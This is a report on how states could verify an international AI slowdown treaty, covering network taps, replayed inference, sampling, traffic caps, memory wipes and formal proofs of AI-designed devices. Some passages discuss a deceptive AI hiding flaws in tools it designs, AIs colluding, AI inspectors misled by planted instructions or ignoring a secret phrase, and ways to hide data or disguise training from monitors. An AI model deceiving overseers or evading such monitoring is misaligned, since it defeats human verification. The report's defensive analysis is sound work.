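The fingerprinting box is weak in this sense, because it can't stop anyone from training a dangerous model. But Yudkowsky was writing about a single output that saves the world, and a verification tool only has to help states keep an agreement. He also allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at something as simple as tic-tac-toe. A small circuit with a short specification is closer to tic-tac-toe than to a plan for saving the world, although a physical box also gives off heat and radio signals that its specification may not mention.

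The agreement could, in turn, provide more time. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a proposal for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. MIRI has published its own treaty, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's view because it would rely on governments for enforcement.

This answer makes success depend on the states, which have to sign the agreement, respond when a tool exposes a violation, and use the extra time well. Yudkowsky observes that learning an AI is planning to kill people does not enable anyone to build one that isn't. Similarly, a tool that helps expose a forbidden training run doesn't shut it down, and a decade of delay achieves little if nobody learns to build safer systems.

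He is probably right about stronger tools, such as AI inspectors and devices that decide whether a model is safe. States could decline to use them, but would be more tempted to use them if simple devices left gaps and officials had become used to AI designs that worked well.

Even simple tools become hard to judge in combination. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, including network taps, power sensors, whistleblower programmes and features built into chips. They describe the layers as largely independent, so that one can catch what another misses. That independence would disappear if a single deceptive AI designed several of them. Suppose three tools each have a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three tools are flawed is 0.1%. If one AI designed all three, and the 10% is the chance that it is deceptive, the chance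 is close to 10%.

States could have a different AI design each layer, though Yudkowsky would expect sufficiently capable AIs to collude. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are a useful backstop because they don't need AI-designed equipment. People would also have to decide for themselves how the layers fit together, because an AI could design a flawless network tap and a flawless power sensor but propose a plan in which nobody searches for disks that staff carry out by hand.

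## The case for simple tools that people can design themselves

States could avoid the dispute over AI designers by using verification tools that people design. Inspectors can count chips, watch doors and interview engineers with methods that nuclear inspectors have used for decades, and engineers already know how to build a device that hashes network traffic. If such tools can support an agreement, AI design would save time, but no state would depend on it.

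Among the researchers behind this view, Scher and Thiergart, Harack and colleagues, and Baker and colleagues asked what states could verify and what they would need to do so. Cankaya designed a complete monitoring system that engineers could, in principle, build from parts already on sale. None of these plans requires an AI designer, although Cankaya's may need an AI inspector for some rules. The researchers were not responding to the proposal for AI-designed tools.

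### What inspectors can do with access

Most of the technical methods that Scher and Thiergart surveyed would need years of research, but the two remain hopeful because physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, a state could show where its AI chips are by listing them in a registry and letting inspectors check that a random sample are where the registry lists them. Cameras and door controls would keep the chips from leaving between visits. Scher and Thiergart thought a registry was feasible within a year, whereas chips that securely report their own location were at least two years away.

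Nuclear inspectors already use simple tools on a large scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

People can fool inspectors, though. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive and costly. It describes a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly shipped servers to China illegally and replaced them with non-working replicas that had copied labels and serial numbers. One of them allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection.

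As a simple remedy, Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet, look for tampered labels and test whether the machines work. If a tenth of the servers in a building are dummies, thirty random tests have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however large the building is.

Counting chips doesn't reveal what they compute, which limits what states can verify through access alone. Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that states can spread training over many small data centres and that treaties will have to cover secret military uses of AI. They still find that states could verify many agreements with existing technology, but these are mostly agreements to cooperate, such as by sharing knowledge of AI risks, sharing chips or pooling resources in a joint project. A slowdown would require limits on data-centre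 computing that they consider unverifiable today.

Harack and colleagues expect monitoring devices outside the chips to close this gap sooner than new functions inside them. A device on a network cable doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival states could make it together in an older factory. They think engineers might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work. New functions inside AI chips would take years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing.

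Baker and colleagues would use both devices and people to verify compliance. Each of their six layers of verification is meant to be sufficient by itself once states have fully developed it.

| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip did | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data that chips exchange, for comparison with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
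| Power meters and similar sensors | Evidence that declared work accounts for all the computing | Analysis probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Accomplices may lie successfully |
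| National intelligence | Information that a state gathers without its rival's help | Other countries find it hard to confirm |

States could start the whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation. Baker and colleagues warn that cheats will probably be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research has made substantial progress. The full set of six layers is therefore still a goal, and an agreement signed soon would rely mainly on whistleblowers and interviews.

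### Switching off what nobody can verify

The draft treaty has a fallback for the period before the equipment is ready. If inspectors can't get enough assurance that a group of chips is not being used for forbidden work, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. This is far easier than finding out what a working chip is doing, because an idle data centre draws little power, gives off little heat and can have its cables unplugged.

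The fallback works for a chip only if inspectors know where it is. The treaty would give states 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s into declared facilities. Smaller clusters are less worrying because even sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run.

Under this rule, chip owners lose money when verification technology is missing, so they have a reason to accept intrusive inspections and pay for better tools. But a state might refuse to sign a treaty that could shut down data centres worth billions of dollars, and a state that later abandoned the treaty could switch its chips back on. The drafters considered destroying chips to prevent this, but didn't think the extra safety clearly justified doing so.

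Military and intelligence sites are harder to monitor. The draft allows sensitive facilities to limit foreign inspectors' access more and rely more on automated monitoring. Inspections can't easily substitute for technology at these sites, so states would have to develop the monitoring equipment or persuade their armed forces to switch off the chips.

### A monitoring system made from existing parts

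Cankaya's system is an attempt to supply that equipment. He wants it to work with existing AI chips, cost less than 10% (preferably less than 1%) of what the monitored hardware costs, and be ready in weeks or months.

The system records evidence continuously and examines a little of it later. Suppose a customer sends a question to a company's AI model:

1. The question and the answer cross a network tap on the cable between the AI servers and the outside world. The tap hashes the passing traffic in fixed groups without interpreting any of it.
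2. The hashes leave the tap along an optical fibre, and both parties receive and store them. The traffic itself stays with the inspected party.
3. The inspected party computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It also writes a manifest, which states what each stretch of traffic contained.
4. At any later time, the inspecting party chooses some hashes at random and challenges the inspected party to produce the data behind them.
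5. The inspected party feeds the data into an auditing environment, a small group of computers inside its own data centre. An air gap separates them from every network except a few closely controlled links.
6. Each party has its own computer there, and a third party has another. Each computer confirms that the data match the hashes, then replays the computation, meaning that it runs the declared model on the recorded question to see whether it produces the recorded answer. It also checks whether the work complied with the agreement.
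7. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a very short result goes to both parties. If nothing is wrong, it may be no more than a list of the hashes they checked.

If the inspected party runs a forbidden model and declares an approved one, the replay will give a different answer. If it invents a harmless conversation to cover the traffic, the invented data won't match the hashes. It can't prepare only the records that will be checked, because the inspectors choose them after it has committed to all of its records.

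The taps are the least speculative part. Stock exchanges use similar devices to keep records that regulators can rely on, and the Frankfurt exchange has installed 60. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the main components needed to monitor the outside connections of a data centre with 200,000 AI chips would cost about $885,000, even if the traffic were a hundred times heavier than he calculates. xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of that size, cost about $9.3 billion, so these components would add roughly 0.01% to the cost.

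Tapping the connections between chips inside the building is harder, because they carry much more data and can't tolerate delay. Cankaya expects to record only random samples there, at up to about 1.5% of the data centre's cost. Inside the racks, where many of the newest chips communicate over copper wires, he would need the manufacturers' help.

### Using equipment that the other side built

Rival states would struggle to make a chip that both could trust, since either might have hidden something in it. Cankaya therefore proposes that each side rely on its own chips and give the other side a way to monitor what those chips send out.

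The inspecting party would supply the tap, because it needs to be able to trust the hashes. The inspected party fears that the tap will send out secrets along with the hashes. So the fibre leaving the tap passes through an optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light between two fibres, and the inspected party gets a copy of everything the tap sends. Any given traffic has only one correct hash, so the inspected party could detect even a single altered bit.

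Passing the hashes on in batches stops the box from signalling through delays, but the box could still hide a message in tiny changes to the brightness of the light. The inspected party's equipment therefore reads the signal and sends it on with a fresh laser. The inspected party could use this equipment to change the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the tap, which compares it with what the tap sent.

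Even a timestamp could hide information in its last digits. The tap therefore sends none, and each party notes when the hashes arrive.

Both parties need to trust only the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures that keep data from going around them. A one-way link can have a laser but no detector at one end, and a detector but no laser at the other. These parts contain no circuits that could run a hidden program. Inspectors can examine the glass in a splitter under a microscope, or remove a part without warning and take it apart in a laboratory. Cankaya describes this in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* as placing the root of trust in physics.

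Replaying a large model takes powerful AI chips, which are much too complicated to examine this way. Each party would therefore use a small, carefully checked computer to control an ordinary AI chip. The small computer gives the chip the recorded question and compares the chip's answer with the recorded one. It withholds the recorded answer from the chip, so a compromised chip can't simply copy it.

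This precaution can fail because the inspected party supplies the question and could hide the false answer inside it, in a form that only a sabotaged chip would recognise. Chips from a different maker would expose the trick, unless the same attacker had sabotaged them too. Comparing the parties' computers is useful only if their hardware and software don't share the same flaws.

### Getting the same answer twice

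Replay also has to account for how AI chips round numbers. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. AI chips split long sums differently depending on their workload, so tiny differences build up and can change which word the model produces.

A cheater could exploit any tolerance for mismatches, so exact matches would be better. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes a way to get them. Widely used AI software gives the same result each time if someone recreates the original conditions closely enough. According to Cankaya, the record must include the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests the chip was handling at once. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the company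 has to log one extra whole number for each step.

With this information, a different kind of processor can imitate the original chip's rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small language model. His program is a proof of concept that he hasn't tuned for speed, and nobody knows how slow the method would be for the largest models.

### How many records to check

Sampling makes a slow replay affordable. Suppose inspectors check a fraction p of all records, and the inspected party has carried out n illicit computations, each in its own record. Each one escapes the sample with probability 1 − p, so the chance of catching at least one is

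1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Here p is the share of records that inspectors check, not the share that conceals a violation. If they check one record in a thousand:

| Illicit computations | Chance that inspectors catch at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling is a good way to enforce limits on large-scale activity. A secret training run or a large forbidden service involves far more than 5,000 computations, so inspectors would almost certainly find some of them. But they would probably miss rare, dangerous requests, such as someone asking a model ten questions about making a weapon, so sampling is a poor way to enforce a ban on them.

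A low percentage of violations can also be a large number. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day, with zero-knowledge proofs in place of the auditing environment. Even with a slow proof system from 2024, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeds, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules, but that could still be nearly five million forbidden requests a day. The parties would have to decide whether that many could do serious harm and, if so, check more records.

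If inspectors recognise only one in ten of the violations they sample, the chance of catching a cheat who runs 5,000 illicit computations falls from 99% to 39%, and the cheat would have to run about 46,000 before the chance returned to 99%. A violation is easy to recognise when the replay gives the wrong answer, but an approved model writing propaganda for a government is hard to recognise because the replay will match the original.

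### Cheats who can't afford to be caught

Ordinary computer security has to withstand attackers who can keep trying after many failures, but a state that secretly breaks a treaty may be exposed by a single failure. Cryptographers call such a cheat a covert adversary. Cankaya designs his system for this kind of adversary, so he can combine several imperfect defences instead of relying on a perfect one. If a continuing violation has an independent 10% chance of being discovered each month, the chance of discovery within two years is 92%.

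But the months may not be independent. Cankaya points out that a state could build a copy of the monitoring system and practise on it in secret, then attack the real one only with a method that had worked reliably. If that method also worked on the real system, it would probably keep working every month. The attacker would still have to defeat every layer at once, including any the copy lacked. Unannounced inspections and possible whistleblowers help because an attacker can't fully rehearse against them.

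A state that expects a decisive military advantage from a secret AI project may go ahead even if it is sure to be caught, as long as it is caught too late. Verification can't deter that state, but it may give other states enough warning to respond.

### Telling cheating from malfunction

A check can fail because the inspected party lied, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a computer's memory, or because the checking software mishandled an unusual case, and it may be unclear which of these happened. A cheat who can plausibly blame a fault has much less to fear from discovery. But an agreement won't last if every fault counts as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence.

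In his system, an inspected party that can't produce data matching a hash fails the challenge outright. This stops a cheater from evading the challenge by losing the records, although an honest party would need good backups. If a replay gives the wrong answer, the parties investigate. If the computers in the auditing environment get different results, they release none of them, and the mismatch leads to an investigation.

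Even a very low rate of false alarms could make cheating hard to detect, since Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. With three million checks a day and one false alarm per million, inspectors would see about 1,100 false alarms a year. That total would typically vary by about 33 through chance alone, so twenty extra alarms caused by cheating wouldn't stand out.

Before relying on the system, the parties would need to test it to learn what ordinary faults look like, and fix the common ones. They would also need to agree on a procedure for investigations. It might begin with another replay on different hardware, then require the inspected party to reveal neighbouring records, and finally let engineers examine the machines. Cankaya says the procedure must end in a clear finding of either error or malice, but leaves its details open because they are partly political.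 This is a serious omission, because the threat of punishment depends on that finding.

Investigations could also help an inspecting party that wants to steal secrets. Its computer in the auditing environment handles confidential data and could leak one bit per audit by choosing whether to cause a disagreement. Over 256 audits, the computer could leak a 256-bit encryption key while causing disagreements in about half of them. Cankaya would set a limit on such faults in advance, which this computer would quickly exceed, but stealing only a few bits would be much harder to notice.

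### What is untested, and where AI could help

Cankaya calls his design a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. Nobody has built the whole system. The tap is the part closest to a detailed design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes taps meant to cover every wire that carries information in or out of a data centre. Outside connections also carry maintenance sessions, file transfers and software messages, and engineers don't yet know whether an operator could account for all of this traffic.

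The addressing information attached to each piece of traffic can carry some hidden messages through a tap. Researchers have used a programmable network switch to rewrite this information at high speed, but a treaty would probably need a simpler device with its functions fixed in the circuit, which nobody has made. Cankaya estimates that about 100 bits a second might still get through, and he considers the true figure the most important unknown for a system that relies only on outside taps.

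Data could also bypass the taps, for instance as radio signals or small changes in the current on a power line. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* warns that the scheme depends critically on preventing this. Cankaya thinks that shielding, filters and jamming could reduce these leaks to below a few thousand bits a second, but that eliminating them would be much harder.

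At 1,000 bits a second, smuggling out a model with a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years, but the same leak could carry nearly two million words of text a day. A cheat could therefore train a model secretly inside the data centre and send out only its answers. To rule this out, inspectors would also have to show that declared work fills the chips' time, or use other methods such as wiping the machines' memory. Neither taps nor replay would reveal a data centre that inspectors didn't know about.

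These gaps make AI help important if time is short. People could probably design every component themselves, but the work could take years, and Cankaya's hope of weeks or months applies to equipment that still needs testing. Using AI to shorten the work by a year or two could mean that the tools are ready when states want them.

Some of the remaining jobs are well suited to an untrusted AI. It could design the fixed circuit for cleaning up network traffic and supply a formal proof that the circuit passes on only what the specification permits. It could speed up the program that imitates an AI chip's rounding, and engineers could compare the program's output with millions of results from real chips. It could also look for ways to smuggle data past the taps, and people could try each one to confirm that it works. Cankaya's rules allow this kind of help. He would never trust a rival's chip,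 even after inspection, but he makes an exception for software that people can formally prove correct.

The three computers in the auditing environment shouldn't all run replay software from the same AI, because they could then share a hidden flaw. Each party should write its own version or get one from an independent source, even if that means doing the same work three times.

The system has to be much more complex if it must judge what a model's answers are for. A short program can tell whether a model is on an approved list, but it can't reliably recognise a covert influence campaign among millions of conversations. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors for this task, but acknowledges that the conversations they read could contain instructions meant to mislead them. One existing design allows its inspector to reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". This limits what the inspector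 can leak, but the parties still have to trust its judgement.

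## Whether the rules can be stated precisely enough to check

A device can meet its specification and still fail to enforce what states agreed, because somebody has to translate the agreement into the specification. The network taps, for example, only record what crossed the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) leaves aside which workloads an agreement should allow and whether the declared ones comply. To decide whether that traffic was permitted, rival teams of engineers need a rule that they would all apply in the same way.

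The rule "this data centre runs models but does not train them" doesn't settle which ways of adapting or improving a model it forbids. A freeze on new models would need something like this rule, since companies would want to keep serving customers with the old ones. Training changes a model's weights and inference doesn't, but companies often adapt a model to a customer by training only a small set of extra weights. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is then trained to favour whatever scored well, so most of the computing is inference. A model can also write notes about its mistakes and read them before its next task, which improves its work without changing any weights.

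*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from the company Lucid Computing, defines "training" as training language models larger than those the data centre may run. This makes the rule easier to enforce, but a company could then train any number of smaller models without breaking it.

### Reading the program

If inspectors may read the program that a data centre runs, they can easily recognise ordinary training code, because after each batch of data it works backwards from the errors to calculate how each weight should change. Baker and colleagues suggest using this structure as one test of whether a declaration is true. Another of their tests would require every model in large-scale use to have a declared training history. They don't know which tests would be enough to expose a false declaration, such as one that presents pieces of different training runs as a single run.

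Code is also much harder to read when its author tries to obscure it, and inspectors would have to recognise training methods invented after the states signed the agreement.

Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out a perfect way to check what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, no method can correctly decide for every possible program whether that program has it.

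No program can determine, for every program, whether it trains a model. This follows from Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Given any program P, one can write a second program Q that runs P and then, if P stops, trains a model. Q trains a model exactly when P stops, so a perfect detector of training could determine whether P stops by examining Q.

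The theorem applies only to programs with unlimited time and memory, which no data centre has, and it rules out only a detector that is right about every program. Inspectors can still reject any program they don't understand. They will then turn away some harmless programs, and companies will have to write code that is easy to judge.

The simplest way to make the rules precise enough to check is to keep a list of approved programs and weights. A contributor to Plan A says the plan relies on such a list. Inspectors would only have to confirm that the program and weights match an entry, which they can do by comparing hashes. Somebody still has to read each program before it goes on the list, and companies change their software often.

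A looser restriction would let companies write their own programs in a limited language. The July 2026 assessment of Plan A suggests using StableHLO, a format that describes a model as a network of standard operations such as matrix multiplication, and limiting how long a chain of operations can be. These computations always finish and inspectors can list every step, so nobody could write Q in this form.

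A company could still write a training step in the restricted language. If one layer of a model multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, the gradient for W is computed by multiplying an error signal by x, which is another matrix multiplication. So the restriction makes programs readable but doesn't exclude training. The rule needs a further clause, for instance that the weights enter the program as fixed values and that no output is large enough to be a new set of weights. Inspectors can measure the size of the output without reading the program.

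### A cap on traffic

Training needs far more communication between chips than inference does, because the chips must combine their gradients, and a gradient is about as large as the model itself. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the difference on two connected machines with two AI chips each. Training sent about a gigabyte per second between the machines, roughly 100,000 times as much as inference, which sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Their rough calculation for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, gives a similar ratio.

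An agreement could therefore say that no rack may send or receive more than 10 megabytes per second, the figure that the July assessment considers. At that rate, sending a one-terabyte update for a model with a trillion weights would take

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

Ordinary training sends an update roughly every ten seconds, so the cap would make it about 10,000 times slower. A rack that answers text questions needs only a few megabytes per second, so the cap would hardly affect it.

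This rule is close to ideal for a checkable design. A device that counts bytes can be very simple, and it works on encrypted traffic, so it doesn't require access to any secrets. But the rule needs several additions. A permitted model with a trillion weights would also take 28 hours to load, so the rule needs an exception for loading. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights first to a server that the inspecting party trusts, to confirm that they are on the approved list. The rule also needs an averaging period for traffic. Their monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds and could miss short bursts, so they added an alarm for total traffic above two gigabytes in an hour. The monitor was also software on the inspected party's own machines, which they admit makes it trivial to fake, so a treaty would need a separate device on the cable.

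The hardest detail to settle is how much data per second the rules should allow. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that a limit of one megabyte per second worked for their small machines, although image generation came close to it, at 700 kilobytes. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack working mainly on images could need 30 to 60 megabytes per second, and sets its cap well above that. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a lower limit of 100 kilobytes per second, on the grounds that today's AI agents only need to output text.

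| Source of the cap | Cap | Time to send a one-terabyte update |
|---|---|---|
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | 100 kilobytes per second for each rack | 116 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 megabyte per second for each two-chip machine | 12 days |
| July assessment of Plan A | 10 megabytes per second for each rack | 28 hours |
| Lucid Computing | 125 megabytes per second for each 72-chip rack | 2.2 hours |

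Engineers could build a device that reliably enforces any of these caps, but they can't work out which cap is right from the words "does not train". A low cap would interfere with permitted work on images and video, and could stop weather simulations, which exchange a lot of data but involve no training. A high cap would leave a cheater more room to train.

### Training that communicates less

Developers have found ways to train models with much less traffic between groups of chips. In DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) warns that such methods could let developers train advanced models on scattered hardware and escape rules that assume large clusters.

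Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained in a run of this kind. The groups exchanged changes to the weights only once every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of 146. The July assessment applies those figures to a model with a trillion weights under the cap of 10 megabytes per second. At four bytes per weight, the changes take up 4 terabytes uncompressed and about 27 gigabytes compressed, which takes about 46 minutes to send. Computing the 30 steps takes only five minutes, at ten seconds each, so the whole run is about ten times slower than normal. The same cap slows ordinary training by a factor of 10,000.

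This estimate may make cheating look easier than it is. Covenant-72B had 20 groups, whereas a leading data centre would need thousands, and nobody has published a comparison with the same model trained in the ordinary way. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried DiLoCo on their two machines, with an exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which set off the alarm. They call this a naive attempt at evasion and don't know whether a dangerous training run could work with much less traffic.

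Lucid Computing would limit memory as well as traffic. Each rack would have only enough memory to run the largest permitted model. Training needs far more memory than inference, so training one copy of a model ten times that size would fill the fast memory of at least 36 racks. The parts of the model would have to communicate constantly through the capped cables. A router would also send each incoming request to a random rack, which would make it hard for one rack to reach a particular other rack. Lucid estimates that such a training run would need at least 350 times as much computing as usual.

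That figure comes from an analysis generated by the AI model Claude, and nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it. The figure also depends on details far from the original rule, such as which racks share a router. If the owner can choose this, the slowdown could be as little as 25 times, so inspectors would have to control the assignments and keep changing them. The system isn't meant to stop anyone from training a model that fits in one rack, or from using reinforcement learning to improve an existing model within one rack.

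Reinforcement learning is a problem for every cap on traffic. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that such caps might barely slow it, because most of the work is inference. The paper also argues that training needs far more communication than inference because of how today's algorithms work. A person who trips over a shoelace can record the lesson in a few words, which take up far less data than a video of the fall. If future training methods can transmit lessons as compactly, the same cap will permit much more training. AI systems that do research could find such methods quickly, so a treaty that sets a numerical cap also needs a way to change it.

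Inspectors could also measure electricity. Training repeats the same steps, which gives its power use a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector for this rhythm that uses a meter outside the chips, and estimates what hiding the rhythm would cost the owner. However, some other kinds of work produce a similar rhythm, and owners can alter their power use. The July assessment describes how Claude trained a small neural network while making a chip's power use trace the outline of a reclining man, with fair success. A rule that defined violations by power readings would therefore work poorly, though an odd reading is a good reason to investigate.

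### Emptying the memory

A training run that rarely communicates has to store its unfinished work between exchanges. Inspectors could require the owner to wipe each rack's memory at intervals and reload only approved files. The rule would then govern what the memory contains, which inspectors can test.

To prove that memory has been wiped, the owner fills it with numbers that look random. Inspectors then ask for the numbers at randomly chosen locations. If the machine can produce them, it must have stored them, which leaves no room for anything else. The wipe has to cover the whole system at once, or the owner could move data out of each part before wiping it.

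*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports that the engineering company Amodo Design has tested this. Sending enough numbers to fill a rack would take two to three hours, so the machine calculates them itself from a short starting value. A cheater might therefore keep secret files and recalculate a number only when inspectors ask for it. Amodo prevents this by making each number depend on a long chain of hashes. Rebuilding a missing number takes at least 65,536 hashes, but the machine must answer within a thousandth of a second, in which time the test processor can compute only about 41,000.

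The first complete trial, on a cheap single-board computer called a Raspberry Pi, wiped over 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of working memory, as well as an attached disk. Amodo then timed the steps on a server with modern AI chips and used the results to estimate times for larger systems. Wiping a system built on Nvidia's GB200 chips could take more than 24 hours, almost entirely because disks are slow to fill. Wiping one tray of such a system without its disks would take about 43 minutes.

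It is less clear how much would survive the wipe. More than 100 terabytes per rack would remain, according to the July assessment's reading of Amodo's figures. Most of that would be spare space inside the disks, which normal software can't reach but a determined owner could. Samdorey expects less than one gibibyte (about a gigabyte) to remain once engineers have stripped down the operating system. A contributor to Plan A suggests allowing disks only outside the racks, which would remove both the spare space and most of the delay.

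Whether a 43-minute wipe is fast enough depends on the method of cheating. A full update takes more than a day to send under the cap of 10 megabytes per second, so the July assessment concludes that wipes should be less than a day apart. A daily 43-minute wipe would take up about 3% of the machine's time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* assumes more inventive cheating. It calls for wiping over 99.99% of the memory every few minutes, and no current wiping method is close to fast enough.

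### Small inputs, small outputs

Reuter and colleagues (2026) look for a property that all large-scale training must lack, whatever the algorithm. They call it compartmentalization, in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*. A data centre's work is compartmentalized if its owner can divide the traffic into pairs, each made up of an input and an output, so that:

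- every input is smaller than a fixed size;
- every output is smaller than a fixed size;
- a computation below a fixed limit produces the output from the input.

The computation may also use the model's weights and code, which the owner must fix in advance. Inspectors check that they can reproduce a random sample of outputs within the three limits. They don't have to decide whether the program is "training", so obscure code doesn't help a cheater and Rice's theorem is not an obstacle.

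In the discussion of the July assessment, one of the paper's authors compared the input for producing an answer with the input for training a model. An answer that draws on a million tokens of text has about two megabytes of input. Reproducing a model trained on a trillion tokens, 30 to 100 times fewer than a modern run uses, would take about a million times as much input and computing. Someone trying to cheat could divide the run into small steps that each use a permitted amount of text, but each step has to start from the unfinished model left by the previous one. For a model the size of the Chinese Kimi K3, the unfinished model and its training records fill 10 to 20 terabytes. They count as input because they weren't among the files fixed in advance, and they are five to ten million times too large.

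Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre can't pass their test during a frontier training run, "even using adversarially designed training algorithms". If so, the rule would last much longer than a traffic cap tuned to today's methods. The July assessment calls the idea promising but reaches no verdict. The argument depends on whether someone cheating could shrink the unfinished model enough to fit, and the author who gave the figures thinks a factor of millions leaves a wide margin.

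The rule still permits a kind of learning that some states might dislike. A model that writes short notes to itself and reads them later passes easily, however much it improves. The inspectors' device would be working correctly in that case, so states that wanted to forbid this kind of learning would need a different rule.

Compartmentalization also requires computers to reproduce outputs exactly, which the method in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* is meant to make possible. Where exact agreement is impractical, states could agree on a limit for the differences. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how well a permitted computation predicts each output. An output predicted with certainty can't carry a hidden message, while one given a probability of one in eight could carry about three bits. Inspectors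 could add up these amounts and compare the total with the limit.

### Rules about what a model is for

None of these measurements can be used to enforce a ban on covert influence campaigns, because an approved model produces the same amount of traffic whether it writes propaganda or advertising copy. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, and reasons that a system able to catch this could also catch unapproved models and secret training.

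Another of his sample rules that is hard to measure would require developers to keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that people can follow what an AI is doing almost as it happens. The reasoning must be necessary for the AI's tasks and must accurately reflect its goals. Inspectors could test whether the reasoning is necessary by removing it and seeing whether the AI still succeeds, but they have no comparable test of whether it reflects the AI's goals. For AI-enabled weapons, Harack and colleagues also expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules.

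States can sometimes replace a rule about purpose with one about procedure. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests preventing misuse by controlling the process that handles every request, rather than by reading users' conversations, which could lead to mass surveillance. An agreement might require each request to pass through an approved filter. Inspectors could then use the same hashes and replays they use for any other program to confirm that the filter ran. But the filter would probably be an AI model, and proof that it ran doesn't show that it classified each request correctly.

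AI inspector agents raise the same problem more directly, because relying on their verdicts seems to bring back the opaque judgement that checkable tools were supposed to avoid. The technology also isn't ready. *Plan A* lists privacy-preserving AI auditing among the "AI Silver Bullet" technologies whose development it proposes to speed up.

Defenders can reply that the agents only flag cases for people to judge. If agents screen three million conversations a day and flag one in 100,000, people have 30 a day to read, which is workable. These reviewers can overturn a false accusation, but they have to read the private conversation to do so.

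The reply doesn't cover the conversations that the agents fail to flag. People could read a random sample of those, but finding no violations in 300 would show only that fewer than about 1% are violations, which could still mean 30,000 a day. They could also plant known violations and count how many the agents catch, which would expose a careless agent but perhaps not a deceptive one that ignores only conversations containing a secret phrase.

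The inspecting party can reduce the danger by supplying its own agent, because undetected violations would harm it most. The inspected party then needs protection only against leaks and false accusations. But the inspecting party still depends on an AI whose judgement it can't fully check. It could limit the damage by using agents only to verify bans on certain uses, and relying on measurements to detect training. A corrupt agent might then hide an influence campaign, but it couldn't affect whether inspectors discover a secret training run.

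## Whether people can confirm that an AI-made design is correct

Once rival states have agreed on a rule and the kind of device that will enforce it, an AI might design the device. Engineers can test the design, but no realistic number of tests will find a flaw that only one input in 2¹²⁸ triggers. A formal proof covers every input, and people can accept one from an author they distrust as long as they know exactly what it establishes.

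### How a formal proof works

The specification and the design must both be written in an unambiguous mathematical language. The proof is a list of small steps, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, one rule is that "B" follows from "A" and "A implies B". A program called the checker goes through the list and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules.

Take the fingerprinting box, which receives blocks of traffic b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, and must send out the hash of each block and nothing else. If H is the hash function, the specification could be:

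for every n, and every possible sequence of n blocks, the output is exactly H(b₁), H(b₂), …, H(bₙ).

"Nothing else" doesn't need a separate clause, because the blocks completely determine the output. The box therefore can't add a message or choose between two outputs.

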